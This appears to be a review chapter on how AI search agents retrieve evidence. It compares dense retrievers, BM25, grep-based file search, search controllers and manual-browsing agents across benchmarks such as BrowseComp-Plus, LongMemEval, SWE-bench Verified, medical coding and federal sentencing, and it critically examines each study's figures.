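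The main doubt about these results is whether they would hold in a larger collection. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding millions of educational web pages, bringing the collection to 9.8 million documents. This was nearly a hundredfold increase, though they describe it as tenfold. The dense retriever still did better than BM25, and they conclude that the original collection is large enough. However, its lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7, which could be chance, for Qwen3-32B, and from 6.5 to 3.6 for Search-R1. BM25 improved, probably because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare, while the dense retriever had many more similar documents to confuse with the right ones. They ran this check only on the two weakest agents, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5's 14-point gain would remain in a larger collection.

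### What remains when the agent has the evidence

Chen and colleagues also tested oracle retrieval, in which the model receives all the evidence documents for each question instead of searching for them. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly this way, up from 35.4% when it searched with the dense retriever, which means about nine-tenths of its failures disappeared. The students reviewed the 54 questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents were sufficient, so those were failures of reasoning.

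Besides improving the ranking of documents, oracle retrieval removes the distractors, supplies full documents instead of the first 512 tokens, and saves the agent from having to write good queries. A high score was also likely because the students had kept only questions that a person could answer from these documents. The 58-point difference is therefore the most that GPT-4.1 could gain from all improvements to searching and reading combined, and a better retriever alone would produce only part of that gain.

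Qwen3-32B's results show especially clearly how much good searching matters. It answered 83.3% of the questions when it was given the evidence, but 10.4% when it had to search. Of its 139 failures with the evidence provided, 50 occurred because the documents did not fit into its context window. Its instructions were to use the search tool, but it averaged less than one search per question. It was only 10 points behind GPT-4.1 when both were given the evidence, and 25 points behind when both had to find it.

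The 512-token limit also lowered the scores. For 13.5% of the questions, no document contains the answer in its first 512 tokens. When GPT-4.1 could open full documents, it opened about two per question and its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Qwen3-32B rarely opened any and gained just over one point. GPT-5 could not open full documents in the retriever experiment, so its 70.1% probably understates what it could have achieved with them.

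### Agents and retrievers trained for search

Search-R1 was trained to search through reinforcement learning, yet it scored only 3.9% with BM25. Qwen3-32B, which had no such training, scored 3.5%, and the two models tied when using the dense retriever. Search-R1 does much better on easier questions. *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists an average of 47.7% exact match for a different version of it on seven standard question sets.

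Search-R1 averaged fewer than two searches per question on BrowseComp-Plus, probably because of the kind of question it was trained on. Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTICRAG-R1*, argue that most training questions for search agents need only one search or a little reasoning. Short attempts then earn rewards more easily than long ones, and the model learns to stop early. Training does not always have this effect. Tongyi-DeepResearch, which was also trained for research tasks, averaged 78 searches per question in the tests by Soudani and colleagues.

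Developers can also train the retriever to suit an agent. A passage can closely match a query and still mislead the agent. In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) therefore scored passages on whether they helped with the current query and whether the agent reached the right final answer after reading them. They then trained a retriever to prefer passages that did well on both. Across seven question sets, the agent using this retriever averaged 45.0% exact match, compared with 41.8% with the next-best retriever. On the two sets where they counted searches, it needed about 10% and 15% fewer than with the next-best retriever. Retrievers that other researchers had trained for single-pass retrieval did not consistently beat general-purpose ones. These questions are much shorter than BrowseComp's, and the agent could search at most five times, so the gain might differ on long tasks.

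CAFE instead trains an agent to request feedback in the middle of a search, which the same model then provides by criticizing the search so far. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with CAFE averaged 52.5% exact match on the seven standard sets, compared with 49.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The gain is modest, but no stronger model provided feedback while the agent worked.

### Deciding when to continue, change course or stop

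An agent that searches many times may waste most of its searches. Soudani and colleagues ran seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus to find when each could first have answered correctly. After each search, they copied the run and told the copy to answer immediately. Most agents came close to their final accuracy after several searches, but kept searching and increasingly retrieved documents they had already seen. In one run, the answer was available at step 8, but the agent didn't give it until step 23.

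Some of those extra steps may have been useful. Unlike the researchers, the agent had no confirmed answer at step 8, and it may have needed further searches to rule out other candidates.

Their remedy is the Retrieval-Aware Agent Controller (RAAC), which supervised the World Cup search above. It uses a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which receives four signals after each search:

- **Document novelty** is the share of the results that the agent has not seen before. In the second World Cup search it was 2 out of 5, or 0.4.
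- **Criteria coverage** is the share of the question's clues for which the agent has found evidence. A partly supported clue counts as half.
- **Query diversity** is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the vectors of the current and previous queries. It is near zero when the agent repeats itself.
- **Similarity to the question** is the cosine similarity between the current query and the original question. A very low value is a warning that the agent has drifted off the subject.

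The controller then lets the agent continue, stops the search and has the agent answer, or intervenes by having Claude write a critique of the search so far and a new query. The instructions set no numerical thresholds but give the most weight to novelty. In the run that had taken 23 steps, the controller helped the agent find the answer by step 4 and stopped it at step 8.

| Agent | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with RAAC | Searches alone | Searches with RAAC |
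|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-Report (7B) | 11.7% | 12.0% | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 23.0% | 26.4% | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| AgentCPM-Explore (4B) | 30.5% | 29.7% | 29.6 | 21.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (30B) | 32.0% | 34.9% | 50.3 | 36.8 |
| ReAct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.7% | 39.1% | 35.3 | 25.4 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch (30B) | 37.9% | 47.9% | 77.8 | 33.6 |
| WebWeaver with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 51.3% | 75.0 | 50.7 |

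The average gain is about 3 percentage points, and the largest is 10. Excluding Tongyi-DeepResearch, the average falls to about 2. Agents also make an average of 14 fewer searches per question, and the controller adds only about 10% to the time an agent takes.

Part of the gain may come from what Claude learned in training rather than from the signals, since five of the seven agents run on much smaller models. In the World Cup example, the controller's query already named the two teams. The names probably came from Claude's training, because its instructions for writing a new query include the agent's reasoning and earlier queries but not the retrieved documents. Claude's training can't explain the whole gain, though, because ReAct and WebWeaver already ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still gained 3.4 and 3.5 points.

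Soudani and colleagues found that novelty was the best predictor of whether a search would find new evidence, and that query diversity was the worst. Yet in their ablations, a controller with only query diversity and the check for drifting off the subject raised average accuracy by 3.0 points, almost as much as the 3.2 points from all four signals. It saved only 3 searches per question, though, while the full controller saved 14. Redirecting an agent that repeats its queries may therefore account for most of the gain in accuracy, while novelty and coverage may mainly help the controller stop useless searches.

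RAAC is a form of event-triggered replanning, since a signal determines when the agent changes course. Soudani and colleagues did not test a version in which Claude suggests a new query every few steps regardless of the signals, so their experiment cannot show that the timing matters.

The paper does describe individual successes and failures. In one run without the controller, Tongyi-DeepResearch searched 89 times for an actress prosecuted over a play in the early 1970s, found none of the relevant documents, and never answered. When the controller was added, it inferred that the country was probably under repressive rule and tried Turkey and then Greece, and the agent answered correctly after 13 steps. On another question, the collection had no document about where a film director had studied. The controller kept suggesting new ways to look for one, and the agent took 63 steps, compared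 with 32 without the controller. In a third case, the controller stopped an agent that had found the right film but was still checking it, and the final response did not give the title.

Early stopping can also reduce the evidence an agent collects. On NeuCLIR, a set of broader research topics, the controller cut AgentCPM-Explore's searches from 25.5 to 12.5, and the share of relevant documents the agent found fell from 52.1% to 42.5%.

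### Scores in late 2026

GPT-5's 70.1% dates from August 2025 and is no longer close to the best result. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) reported 90.5% for GPT-5.5 in September 2026. Its baseline, an existing agent called Pi-Serini, scored 83.1% with the same model. Both systems used BM25.

The improvement comes from the first search. A long question mixes many clues, and a single query containing all of them tends to find documents that match none of them well. Question's Gambit has the model list the clues, then searches for each one separately. A language model expands each clue with wording from the documents found, and the system searches again. Another model then scores all the results against the full question. The agent starts with the best ones and then searches as usual.

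These results weaken the case that an agent needs a dense retriever. GPT-5.5 with BM25 scored higher than GPT-5 had with the dense retriever, and Hamidi Rad and colleagues say that well-configured BM25 can already find good evidence for strong agents. But GPT-5.5 is a newer model, and Pi-Serini lets it read full documents. Measuring the dense retriever's remaining advantage would require running GPT-5.5 with both retrievers in the same harness. The 7.4-point gain from a better first search also required extra computation, because each clue needs two searches. The paper's comparison of search counts includes only the agent's own searches.

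*CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026) changed how much text each search returns. Retrievers work better on long passages, which provide context, but everything they return stays in the agent's input for the rest of the task. CORE searches passages of up to 1,024 tokens, then gives the agent only the most relevant snippet of roughly 100 tokens from each. Ten snippets come to about 1,000 tokens per search, compared with up to 2,560 in the 2025 experiment. The agent can request more text around a snippet, and CORE replaces repeated snippets with short references. Vuong and colleagues report that CORE beat two other harnesses on three benchmarks, including one with 553 million documents, with all three models they tried. Other recent systems replace the retriever and let the agent search raw files with command-line tools.

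Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even though the questions and documents are the same. Vuong and colleagues report 80.1% for Tongyi-DeepResearch, while Soudani and colleagues report 37.9% for it on its own. The retriever, the amount of text the agent sees, and the model that judges the answers can all affect the score. The 2025 paper used GPT-4.1 as its judge and CORE used GPT-5.5, while *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) lists Qwen3-32B as the judge in the official protocol.

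## Agents that search raw files instead of using a retriever

BM25 and dense retrieval both rank the documents in a collection and return the top few to the agent. In direct corpus interaction, the agent searches the files itself with commands that programmers use to search code, such as grep, which prints every line containing a given string or pattern. This requires no index or precomputed vectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed collection that Chen and colleagues built. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 69.0% with a dense retriever to 80.0% when it searched the files directly.

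### From one clue to the next

One question asks which club a footballer belonged to, and identifies him through a match his side lost in the second half of the twentieth century. The match ended 1–0 before fewer than 35,000 people, with one yellow card and two substitutions by each team. The scorer later said in an article that he had relied on technique rather than power. Two players on the losing side were born in the same year as the scorer, less than a month apart. The question is about the older of the two, whom one of the scorer's teammates mentioned in the same article.

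The agent took 80 turns, of which these were the main steps:

1. It reasoned that the two substitutions pointed to a match between 1970 and 1993, perhaps at a World Cup, and listed the files saved from ESPN's British site.
2. One file name contained "England 1-0 Belgium" and the date 26 June 1990. The agent opened the file, which gave an attendance of 34,520, the right numbers of cards and substitutions, and David Platt as the scorer.
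3. It then opened a Guardian article in which the players recall the match. Platt describes his goal as "all technique", and Chris Waddle says that he had often seen Belgium's Enzo Scifo do well at Auxerre.
4. It checked the birth dates. Scifo was born on 19 February 1966 and his teammate Stéphane Demol 20 days later, so the answer was AJ Auxerre.

File names helped a lot here. Each file is named after its page's title and sits in a folder named after its website, so the agent can browse the collection as well as search it. Elsewhere the agent often chains searches, first finding the lines that contain one word and then searching those lines for another. Only 9% of its shell commands read a whole document.

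Exact matching fails when the agent guesses the wrong words. Another question concerned a player whom an opponent squirted with a water bottle in 2019. The agent first searched for "water bottle squirt" and "water bottle scuffle 2019", but neither phrase occurs in the collection. After 92 turns it answered Inter Milan, but the correct answer was FC Krasnodar. Li and colleagues write that the agent had identified the right player, Denis Suárez of Barcelona. It probably had the wrong player too, because Krasnodar is not among the European opponents it listed for Barcelona that season. A dense retriever might have found a match report that described the incident in other words.

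### How much of the gain comes from file search

The main comparison covered all 830 questions. The estimated cost of running the model fell from $1,440 to $1,016, or from about $1.73 to $1.22 per question. The file-searching agent correctly answered 176 questions that the retriever-based agent missed, and missed 76 that the retriever-based agent got right. The difference of 100 questions doesn't quite match an 11-point gap in accuracy, which would be about 91 questions, but either number is far too large to be due to chance.

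The two agents differed in more than how they searched, though. The file-searching agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has its own instructions and way of handling long records. The retriever-based agent ran in the benchmark's official pipeline. An agent with file access can also read whole documents, which alone had raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 8 points in the 2025 experiments.

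Li and colleagues also tested a simpler agent on 100 questions, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. It scored 32% with BM25 and 45% with the dense retriever. With only grep and a tool for reading files, it scored 61%, making about as many tool calls as with the dense retriever and costing less. With a full set of shell commands, it reached 73% but made nearly twice as many calls and cost twice as much as with the dense retriever.

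Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, repeated the test on their own sample of 100 questions with a BM25 agent that could open full documents. With GPT-5.4 nano, the BM25 agent scored 65% and file search scored 71%, a gap of 6 points, down from 41 in the earlier test. The samples and judges differed, but file search scored about the same in both papers, so most of the change comes from the stronger BM25 agent.

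| Model | BM25 agent | File search | File search within BM25 results (RISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 73% ($0.61) | 60% ($0.52) | 78% ($0.38) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68% ($0.46) | 78% ($1.10) | 78% ($0.28) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 65% ($0.06) | 71% ($0.20) | 68% ($0.05) |

The amounts in brackets are costs per question. File search was more accurate than the BM25 agent with two of the three models, and it cost more with both. Unfinished runs explain much of the two largest accuracy gaps. With MiMo, file search ran out of time on 18 questions, and with GPT-5.4 mini, the BM25 agent gave no answer to 12 questions. Zhuang and colleagues ran everything on a MacBook Air, so a faster computer would probably have prevented some of the timeouts.

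### Finding documents and using them

Li and colleagues argue that file search helps mainly because the agent makes better use of the documents it finds, and less because it finds more of them. They support this with two measures. Coverage is the share of a question's gold documents (the ones that support the answer, usually one to four) that appear anywhere in the agent's record. Localization measures how narrowly the agent focused on a passage within each gold document it found:

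localization = 1 − log(a) / log(b)

Here b is the document's length in fixed-size segments, and a is the length of the shortest excerpt from it that the agent saw. For a 100-segment document, a one-segment excerpt scores 1, a ten-segment excerpt scores 0.5, and the whole document scores 0. The final score is the average over the gold documents found.

With GPT-5.4 nano, file search had an average coverage of 28.0%, compared with 56.7% for the dense retriever. It found at least one gold document for 70% of questions, compared with 74% for the retriever, and its localization score was higher, at 48.4 compared with 21.7. The file-search agent found about half as many of the supporting documents but answered far more questions correctly.

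The coverage result is strong evidence that finding more documents was not the cause. The localization result is much weaker, because it largely reflects the output format. Grep prints single lines and a retriever returns long excerpts, so grep scores higher even if the line it prints is useless.

The 176 questions that only Claude Code answered correctly are more informative. The retriever-based agent had found every gold document for 59 of them, some for 83, and none for 34. Li and colleagues emphasize that in 142 cases it had found at least one gold document. But in 117 cases it had also missed at least one, so poor retrieval may have contributed to two-thirds of these failures. Even in the other 59, the agent may have seen only an excerpt that left out the important passage.

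### Larger collections and longer records

A broad grep command reads every file and prints every match, so a larger collection makes it slower and adds irrelevant lines. Li and colleagues added random web pages to the collection and ran the Claude Code agent on 100 questions. Doubling the collection from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised tool calls per question from 38.5 to 86.9, more than doubled the cost, and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs reached the tool-call limit.

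Zhuang and colleagues found a gentler decline with GPT-5.4 nano, from 71% at 100,000 documents to 60% at a million, where 33 of the 100 runs ran out of time. Better software can fix part of the speed problem. *GrepSeek* (2026), which trains an agent for this kind of search, made shell searches up to 77 times faster on 21 million documents without changing their results. The agent still has too many matches to read, and plain grep does little to rank them. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) instead has the agent write logical queries for an index that can rank the results.

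The most successful remedy so far is to bring back the retriever to choose which documents the agent searches. In RISE, which Zhuang and colleagues propose, each query uses BM25 to place up to 1,000 documents in a folder, which the agent searches with shell commands. RISE also adds a table of contents to every document, which raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Without these tables, RISE with GPT-5.4 mini scored 77% at 100,000 documents and 81% at a million.

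*DR-DCI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design on all 830 questions. With GPT-5.4 nano, the design scored 71.2%, compared with 62.9% for searching the whole collection, and it still worked with 10 million documents. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) also uses relevance rankings to decide where a file search starts and which matches the model sees. In all these systems, a retriever or ranking narrows the search, and the agent can still look for exact words inside the documents.

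Search output also fills the agent's context window. Li and colleagues compared five ways of managing it, again with GPT-5.4 nano and 100 questions.

| What the harness does | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 72% | $0.072 |
| Cuts each result to 50,000 characters | 75% | $0.072 |
| Cuts each result to 20,000 characters | 69% | $0.059 |
| Also clears old results when the total grows too large | 77% | $0.111 |
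| Also summarizes the history if it is still too long | 73% | $0.102 |

The paper concludes that clearing old results works best and that summarizing goes too far. But the best method answered only eight more questions correctly than the worst, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was also unusually easy. The method that scored 77% on it scored 62.9% on the full set.

### Grep and vector search in past conversations

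*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search (dense retrieval) on conversation histories. The study used 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests recall of facts a user or assistant mentioned in earlier conversations. Each question comes with a history of 39 to 66 sessions, most of them irrelevant. The researchers ran five models in their own harness, Chronos, and in command-line agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

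In the first experiment, grep beat vector search by 1.7 to 23.3 points in all ten combinations of model and harness when the tool returned its results directly. The harness mattered just as much. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. When the tool saved its results to a file that the agent had to open, vector search won in five of the ten combinations. In OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.4's score with grep fell from 93.1% to 55.2% with this change, although the search was the same.

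The second experiment varied the number of irrelevant sessions. Neither method declined steadily as the history grew, and which one did better depended on the model and harness. With the full history, this experiment should have reproduced the first one, but many of the scores are very different:

| Model and harness | Grep, first experiment | Vector, first experiment | Grep, second experiment | Vector, second experiment |
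|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1% | 83.6% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7% | 75.0% | 94.0% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 55.2% | 44.0% | 81.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 89.7% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9% | 75.0% | 78.5% | 89.7% |

In the second experiment, vector search won in five of the nine combinations with complete results, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Some of the grep scores are also hard to believe. For example, one is 90.0%, which a single run over 116 questions cannot produce. In Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Pro trails Claude Opus 4.6 by exactly 3.1 points at all five history lengths, which is unlikely if the scores were measured separately. Some of these numbers may be estimates, so the second experiment is weak evidence about how distracting text affects grep.

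The first experiment also has two problems. Chronos begins every run with 15 results from vector search, even when the agent can use only grep afterwards. The questions also favor grep, because many of the answers are exact dates, numbers or names. Sen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that vector search may do better when the evidence rarely uses the same words as the question, as in a synthesis of scientific papers.

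### A list of files for a coding agent

Coding agents already search files with grep, and they can spend much of their effort looking for the right file. Chen, Yang and colleagues (*CodeGrep*, 2026) trained a separate 14-billion-parameter model to find the files instead. It searches the program's code for up to three rounds and returns a short list of files. The researchers added this list to the instructions of an unchanged coding agent, OpenHands with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and tested the agent on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench.

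In one issue, adding a certain kind of field to a database crashed the web framework Django. Without the list, the agent searched for "oauth2", a word from the bug report that doesn't occur in Django's code. It used 74 actions and 3.2 million tokens without producing a fix. With the list, it opened the right file on its sixth action and produced a fix that passed the tests, using 15 actions and 307,000 tokens in total.

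Such large savings were not typical. With the list, the agent solved 135 issues (27.0%), up from 129 (25.8%). It solved 39 issues only with the list and 33 only without it, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The effect on rounds and tokens is clearer. Solved issues took 15% fewer rounds and 19% fewer tokens on average, though the averages with and without the list cover different issues. On the 96 issues that the agent solved both ways, it used 9% fewer rounds and 15% fewer tokens with the list. These figures seem to count only the coding agent's own tokens, so including the second model's searches would reduce the saving.

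Less accurate file lists did not help the agent. With files chosen by BM25, it solved 25.2% of issues and used 21% more tokens per solved issue. With a dense retriever for code, it solved 25.8% and used 7% fewer. The researchers attribute this to differences in precision, the share of listed files that are relevant, which was 0.375 for BM25, 0.445 for the dense retriever and 0.677 for CodeGrep. They propose that a list starts to help at a precision somewhere between 0.45 and 0.68.

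The earlier versions of CodeGrep don't fit this explanation well. The first had a precision of 0.641 and saved less than 1% of tokens, while the second had a lower precision, 0.589, and saved 7%. Irrelevant files probably do distract the agent, but precision alone does not predict how many tokens a list of files will save.

### Reading the whole text

If a text fits into the context window, the model can read all of it and skip the search. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, compared this with RAG on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts. They also trained a version of Qwen3-8B to quote relevant passages while it reasons. Besides rewarding correct answers, the training gives each quoted passage s a reward:

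r = 1 − L(s | question, text) / L(s)

L measures how hard it is for another model to predict the passage, with or without being given the question and text. If providing them lowers L from 5 to 0.5, the reward is 0.9. The reward is smaller for a common phrase because it is easy to predict even without them.

| Method | All questions | Under 32K | 32K–128K | Over 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, whole text | 33.0% | 36.2% | 29.4% | 35.0% |
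| Qwen3-8B, single-pass retrieval | 34.6% | 38.5% | 28.8% | 39.8% |
| LongR, whole text | 36.2% | 38.8% | 32.7% | 39.1% |
| R-Search-7B, agentic retrieval | 28.4% | 28.9% | 27.9% | 28.7% |

The untrained model scored 1.6 points higher with retrieval than when it read the whole text, but that is a difference of only eight questions and could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the model reasoned at length before answering when it read the whole text but not when it used retrieval. Retrieval did relatively best on the longest texts, where it gained almost 5 points and slightly outscored LongR. Such texts may be too long for a model of this size to take in fully, while a retriever can search the whole text.

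LongR's lead over retrieval is also 1.6 points, and its score varied between 35.8% and 37.8% when Yu and colleagues changed only the random seed. The reward for quoting does seem to help, since a model with the same instructions but no such reward scored 31.8%. The low score for agentic retrieval is less informative, because R-Search uses a different, smaller model and guessing alone would score about 25%. Yu and colleagues did not give the LongR model retrieved passages, so it is unknown whether retrieval would help a model that has learned to find and quote evidence itself.

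## Following long manuals: medical coding and federal sentencing

Some professional work is harder to finish than a BrowseComp-Plus question, where most of the work is finding the right documents. In these professional jobs, a manual sets out every rule, but the worker must apply dozens of them in order, and each decision affects later ones. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on two such jobs: coding hospital records and calculating offense levels under the US federal sentencing guidelines. Across four ways of giving it access to the manuals, the model got at most 1% of the hospital records and 15.5% of the sentencing cases exactly right.

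### Two jobs with written rules

For billing, hospital coders translate each patient's stay into a list of codes from ICD-10-CM, the US classification of diagnoses. The coding test has 1,000 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of US hospital records. The system reads the discharge summary, a doctor's account of the stay, and must produce the same set of codes as the hospital's coders. The coders' lists average 12.85 codes, and 620 of the 1,000 lists have ten or more. The manual consists of a 1,304-page alphabetical index of medical terms, a 1,942-page list that defines 34,502 codes, and 120 pages of guidelines on which codes to include and in what order.

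One patient with metastatic prostate cancer was constipated because of opioid painkillers. The index leads from constipation to a family of codes, and the list of definitions shows which one fits. The manual also requires a separate code for the opioid's adverse effect, so the coder must look that up too. The coder must then decide which of the patient's many other conditions affected the hospital stay. The reference answer has 17 codes.

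The sentencing test has 200 cases, each with a summary of about 65 facts. The answer is the total offense level, a number that judges combine with the defendant's criminal history to find the recommended prison term. The system has the federal criminal code and the sentencing guidelines for the right year. The 2021 guidelines alone are 608 pages long.

In one case, the defendant faced three counts: conspiracy to commit bank fraud, aggravated identity theft, and conspiracy to make or distribute marijuana.

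1. An appendix to the guidelines shows which guideline applies to each statute. The fraud and marijuana counts fall under different ones. Identity theft stays out of the calculation because it carries its own consecutive sentence.
2. The fraud count starts at level 7. The guidelines add 16 levels for the money lost, 2 for the number of victims, 2 for sophisticated methods and 3 for the defendant's role, which makes 30.
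3. The marijuana count starts at 24. Keeping premises for the drugs adds 2 and the defendant's role adds 3, which makes 29.
4. The grouping rules count the more serious offense as one unit. The other adds a second unit because it is only one level lower. Two units add 2 levels to the higher figure, which makes 32.
5. The defendant accepted responsibility, which subtracts 3. The total is 29.

A correct total doesn't prove that the system followed the manual correctly. If the system leaves out the defendant's role in the marijuana count, that count drops to 26, but the total is still 29 because an offense up to four levels below the most serious one adds a full unit. If it instead leaves out the defendant's role in the fraud, that count drops to 27 and marijuana becomes the more serious offense. The total is then 29 + 2 − 3 = 28, only one level too low.

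### Four ways to give GPT-5 the manual

The single-pass RAG system searches the manual once, while the agentic one can follow a broad search on the whole case with narrower ones.

The ReAct system browses the manual with eight tools for coding and seven for sentencing. One tool opens a heading in the index, for example, and another looks up a statute in the appendix. The harness uses the same tools but divides the job among specialized workers, which pass short reports to one another. In sentencing cases, one worker identifies the statute and another finds the guideline. Others apply the main offense rules and later adjustments, and the last one checks the total.

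| System | Coding: exact match | Coding: precision | Coding: recall | Primary diagnosis correct | Sentencing: exact match | Sentencing: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass RAG | 1% | 52% | 33% | 42.7% | 7.5% | 2.87 levels |
| Agentic RAG | 1% | 59% | 37% | 45.7% | 11% | 2.80 levels |
| ReAct browsing | 1% | 58.9% | 26.8% | 20% | 15.5% | 3.04 levels |
| Harness with workers | 0.7% | 59.9% | 27.4% | 50.1% | 14.5% | 2.34 levels |

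Precision is the share of the system's codes that are on the reference list, and recall is the share of the reference codes that the system finds. The primary diagnosis is the code that must be listed first.

The ranking of the systems depends on the measure. ReAct browsing got the most sentencing cases exactly right but had the largest mean error. When it was wrong, it was off by about 3.6 levels on average, compared with less than 3 for the harness. Three levels can change the recommended sentence by tens of months. In coding, agentic RAG found more of the correct codes than either browsing system. ReAct and the harness had almost the same precision and recall, but the harness was two and a half times as likely to list the right diagnosis first. They probably chose similar codes and differed mainly in how they ordered them.

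ReAct got nine more of the 200 sentencing cases right than agentic RAG, a difference that could be chance. Its 16-case lead over single-pass RAG is more likely to be real. The harness is harder to rank because the model provider's content filter stopped 35 of its 200 cases after the agent retrieved certain statutes. Its reported 14.5% could mean 29 correct answers out of 200 or 24 out of the 165 cases that finished. If Soni and colleagues counted the 35 stopped cases as failures, the harness was right in 17.6% of the cases it finished.

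### Why almost no coding answers match

Exact match is a very strict measure for long lists. If a system had a 70% chance of getting each of 12.85 codes right, independently, it would get the whole list right about 1% of the time. At 90% per code, that would rise to 26%, and the system would need about 95% per code to get half the lists right. GPT-5 was far below 70%, so its few exact matches probably came mostly from records with short lists.

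The systems also listed too few codes. Their precision and recall imply that the two RAG systems gave about eight codes per record and the two browsing systems about six, while the reference lists had nearly 13. The instructions for the RAG systems told GPT-5 to prefer "conservative omission over guessing". This may be reasonable for billing, but it makes a complete list unlikely.

A score of 1% is also normal for these records. *Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of six classifiers built for medical coding exceeded 1.1% exact match on any of three MIMIC datasets. It also cites two British studies in which human coders got 54% and 67.5% of cases completely right. People are clearly better than 1%, but the British studies used different records and coding rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

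Errors in the reference lists lower the scores further. In *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020) found signs that some common codes in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, were under-coded by up to 35%. If 5% of the codes in the reference lists were wrong, a perfect coder would match only about half of the lists. Soni and colleagues argue that such noise is unlikely to explain GPT-5's recall of 37% or its primary-diagnosis accuracy of 50.1%. This is a good argument that GPT-5 codes badly, but the exact-match score adds little further evidence.

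The sentencing answers have a different weakness because they come from sentencing memoranda, in which one side proposes an offense level to the judge. Soni and colleagues used the government's memorandum when they could, and human reviewers checked that the case documents supported the proposed level. A judge could still have reached a different level, since the two sides often disagree about matters such as the size of the loss. Some of the GPT-5 answers marked wrong may therefore be defensible readings of the guidelines.

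### Wrong turns early in the procedure

Soni and colleagues examined 50 failed ReAct runs, 25 from each task, and labeled each by its first visible mistake. They classified 38 as "global inconsistency". In coding, this usually meant that the agent chose the wrong index term or family of codes early on, then worked consistently within the wrong branch. In sentencing, the agent either started from the wrong guideline or combined the counts without checking the whole calculation. Seven runs stopped too early. The remaining five, all in sentencing, missed a required element such as a mandatory reduction.

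Early mistakes are hard to catch, because an agent that looks up the wrong disease may still read its entry carefully and choose the most specific code there. Checking each step against the previous one would not reveal the error. Soni and colleagues suggest that future systems keep better track of their decisions, verify the result before finishing, and go back when something conflicts, but they did not test any of these changes.

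Labeling each run by its first mistake also leaves out later mistakes. Only three of the 25 coding runs were labeled as stopping too early, yet ReAct listed fewer than half as many codes as the reference lists contain, so many of the runs labeled as taking a wrong branch must also have missed a lot of codes. The labels don't separate retrieval failures from reasoning failures either. An agent may choose the wrong index term because it never saw the right one, or because it saw both and misjudged them.

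### Coding without the manual

Soni and colleagues conclude that access to the relevant information "is not enough" and that carrying out the whole procedure is the harder problem. The low scores show that these systems need more than access, but the experiment can't show how much access helped because all four had the manual.

Eng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, provide the missing comparison for medical coding by testing three models on MIMIC-IV records with and without nine tools for searching the manual. One set had 150 records, chosen to include many rare codes. Another had 153 records involving injuries or their external causes, for which the rules often require several linked codes. For instance, a patient who fell at home may need codes for the injury, the fall and the place. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The F1 score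 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

| Codes | F1 with tools | F1 without | Recall with tools | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types, rare | 0.354 | 0.182 | 39.9% | 32.2% |
| All types, common | 0.577 | 0.498 | 50.5% | 46.0% |
| Injuries and causes, rare | 0.276 | 0.142 | 26.9% | 16.1% |
| Injuries and causes, common | 0.280 | 0.050 | 24.1% | 2.8% |

The tools helped most where the models' memory was weakest. Without the tools, Opus almost never produced the common injury and cause codes, and the other two models did just as badly. Across common codes of all types, the tools helped two models slightly, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did slightly worse with them.

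Part of the gain comes from filtering out invented codes, since the tool system rejects any code that the agent has not found through a search. On rare codes, Opus's precision rose from 12.7% to 31.7%, a much larger change than in recall. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit, because Eng and colleagues say they used the same prompt in both conditions, and that prompt tells the model not to rely on memorized codes.

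They also traced where the agents failed on the injury records. Between 66% and 86% of the missed codes, depending on the type, had never appeared in any search result, which counts against the view that finding information is the easier part. But the agents had looked up 74% to 95% of the wrong codes they submitted, so they also misjudged whether the entries they found applied.

Finding and applying are hard to separate completely, though. A discharge summary may contain nothing that suggests a code for the place of an accident, but the coder looks for one because a guideline requires it. An agent that doesn't apply the guideline never searches for the code, so its mistake looks like a retrieval failure.

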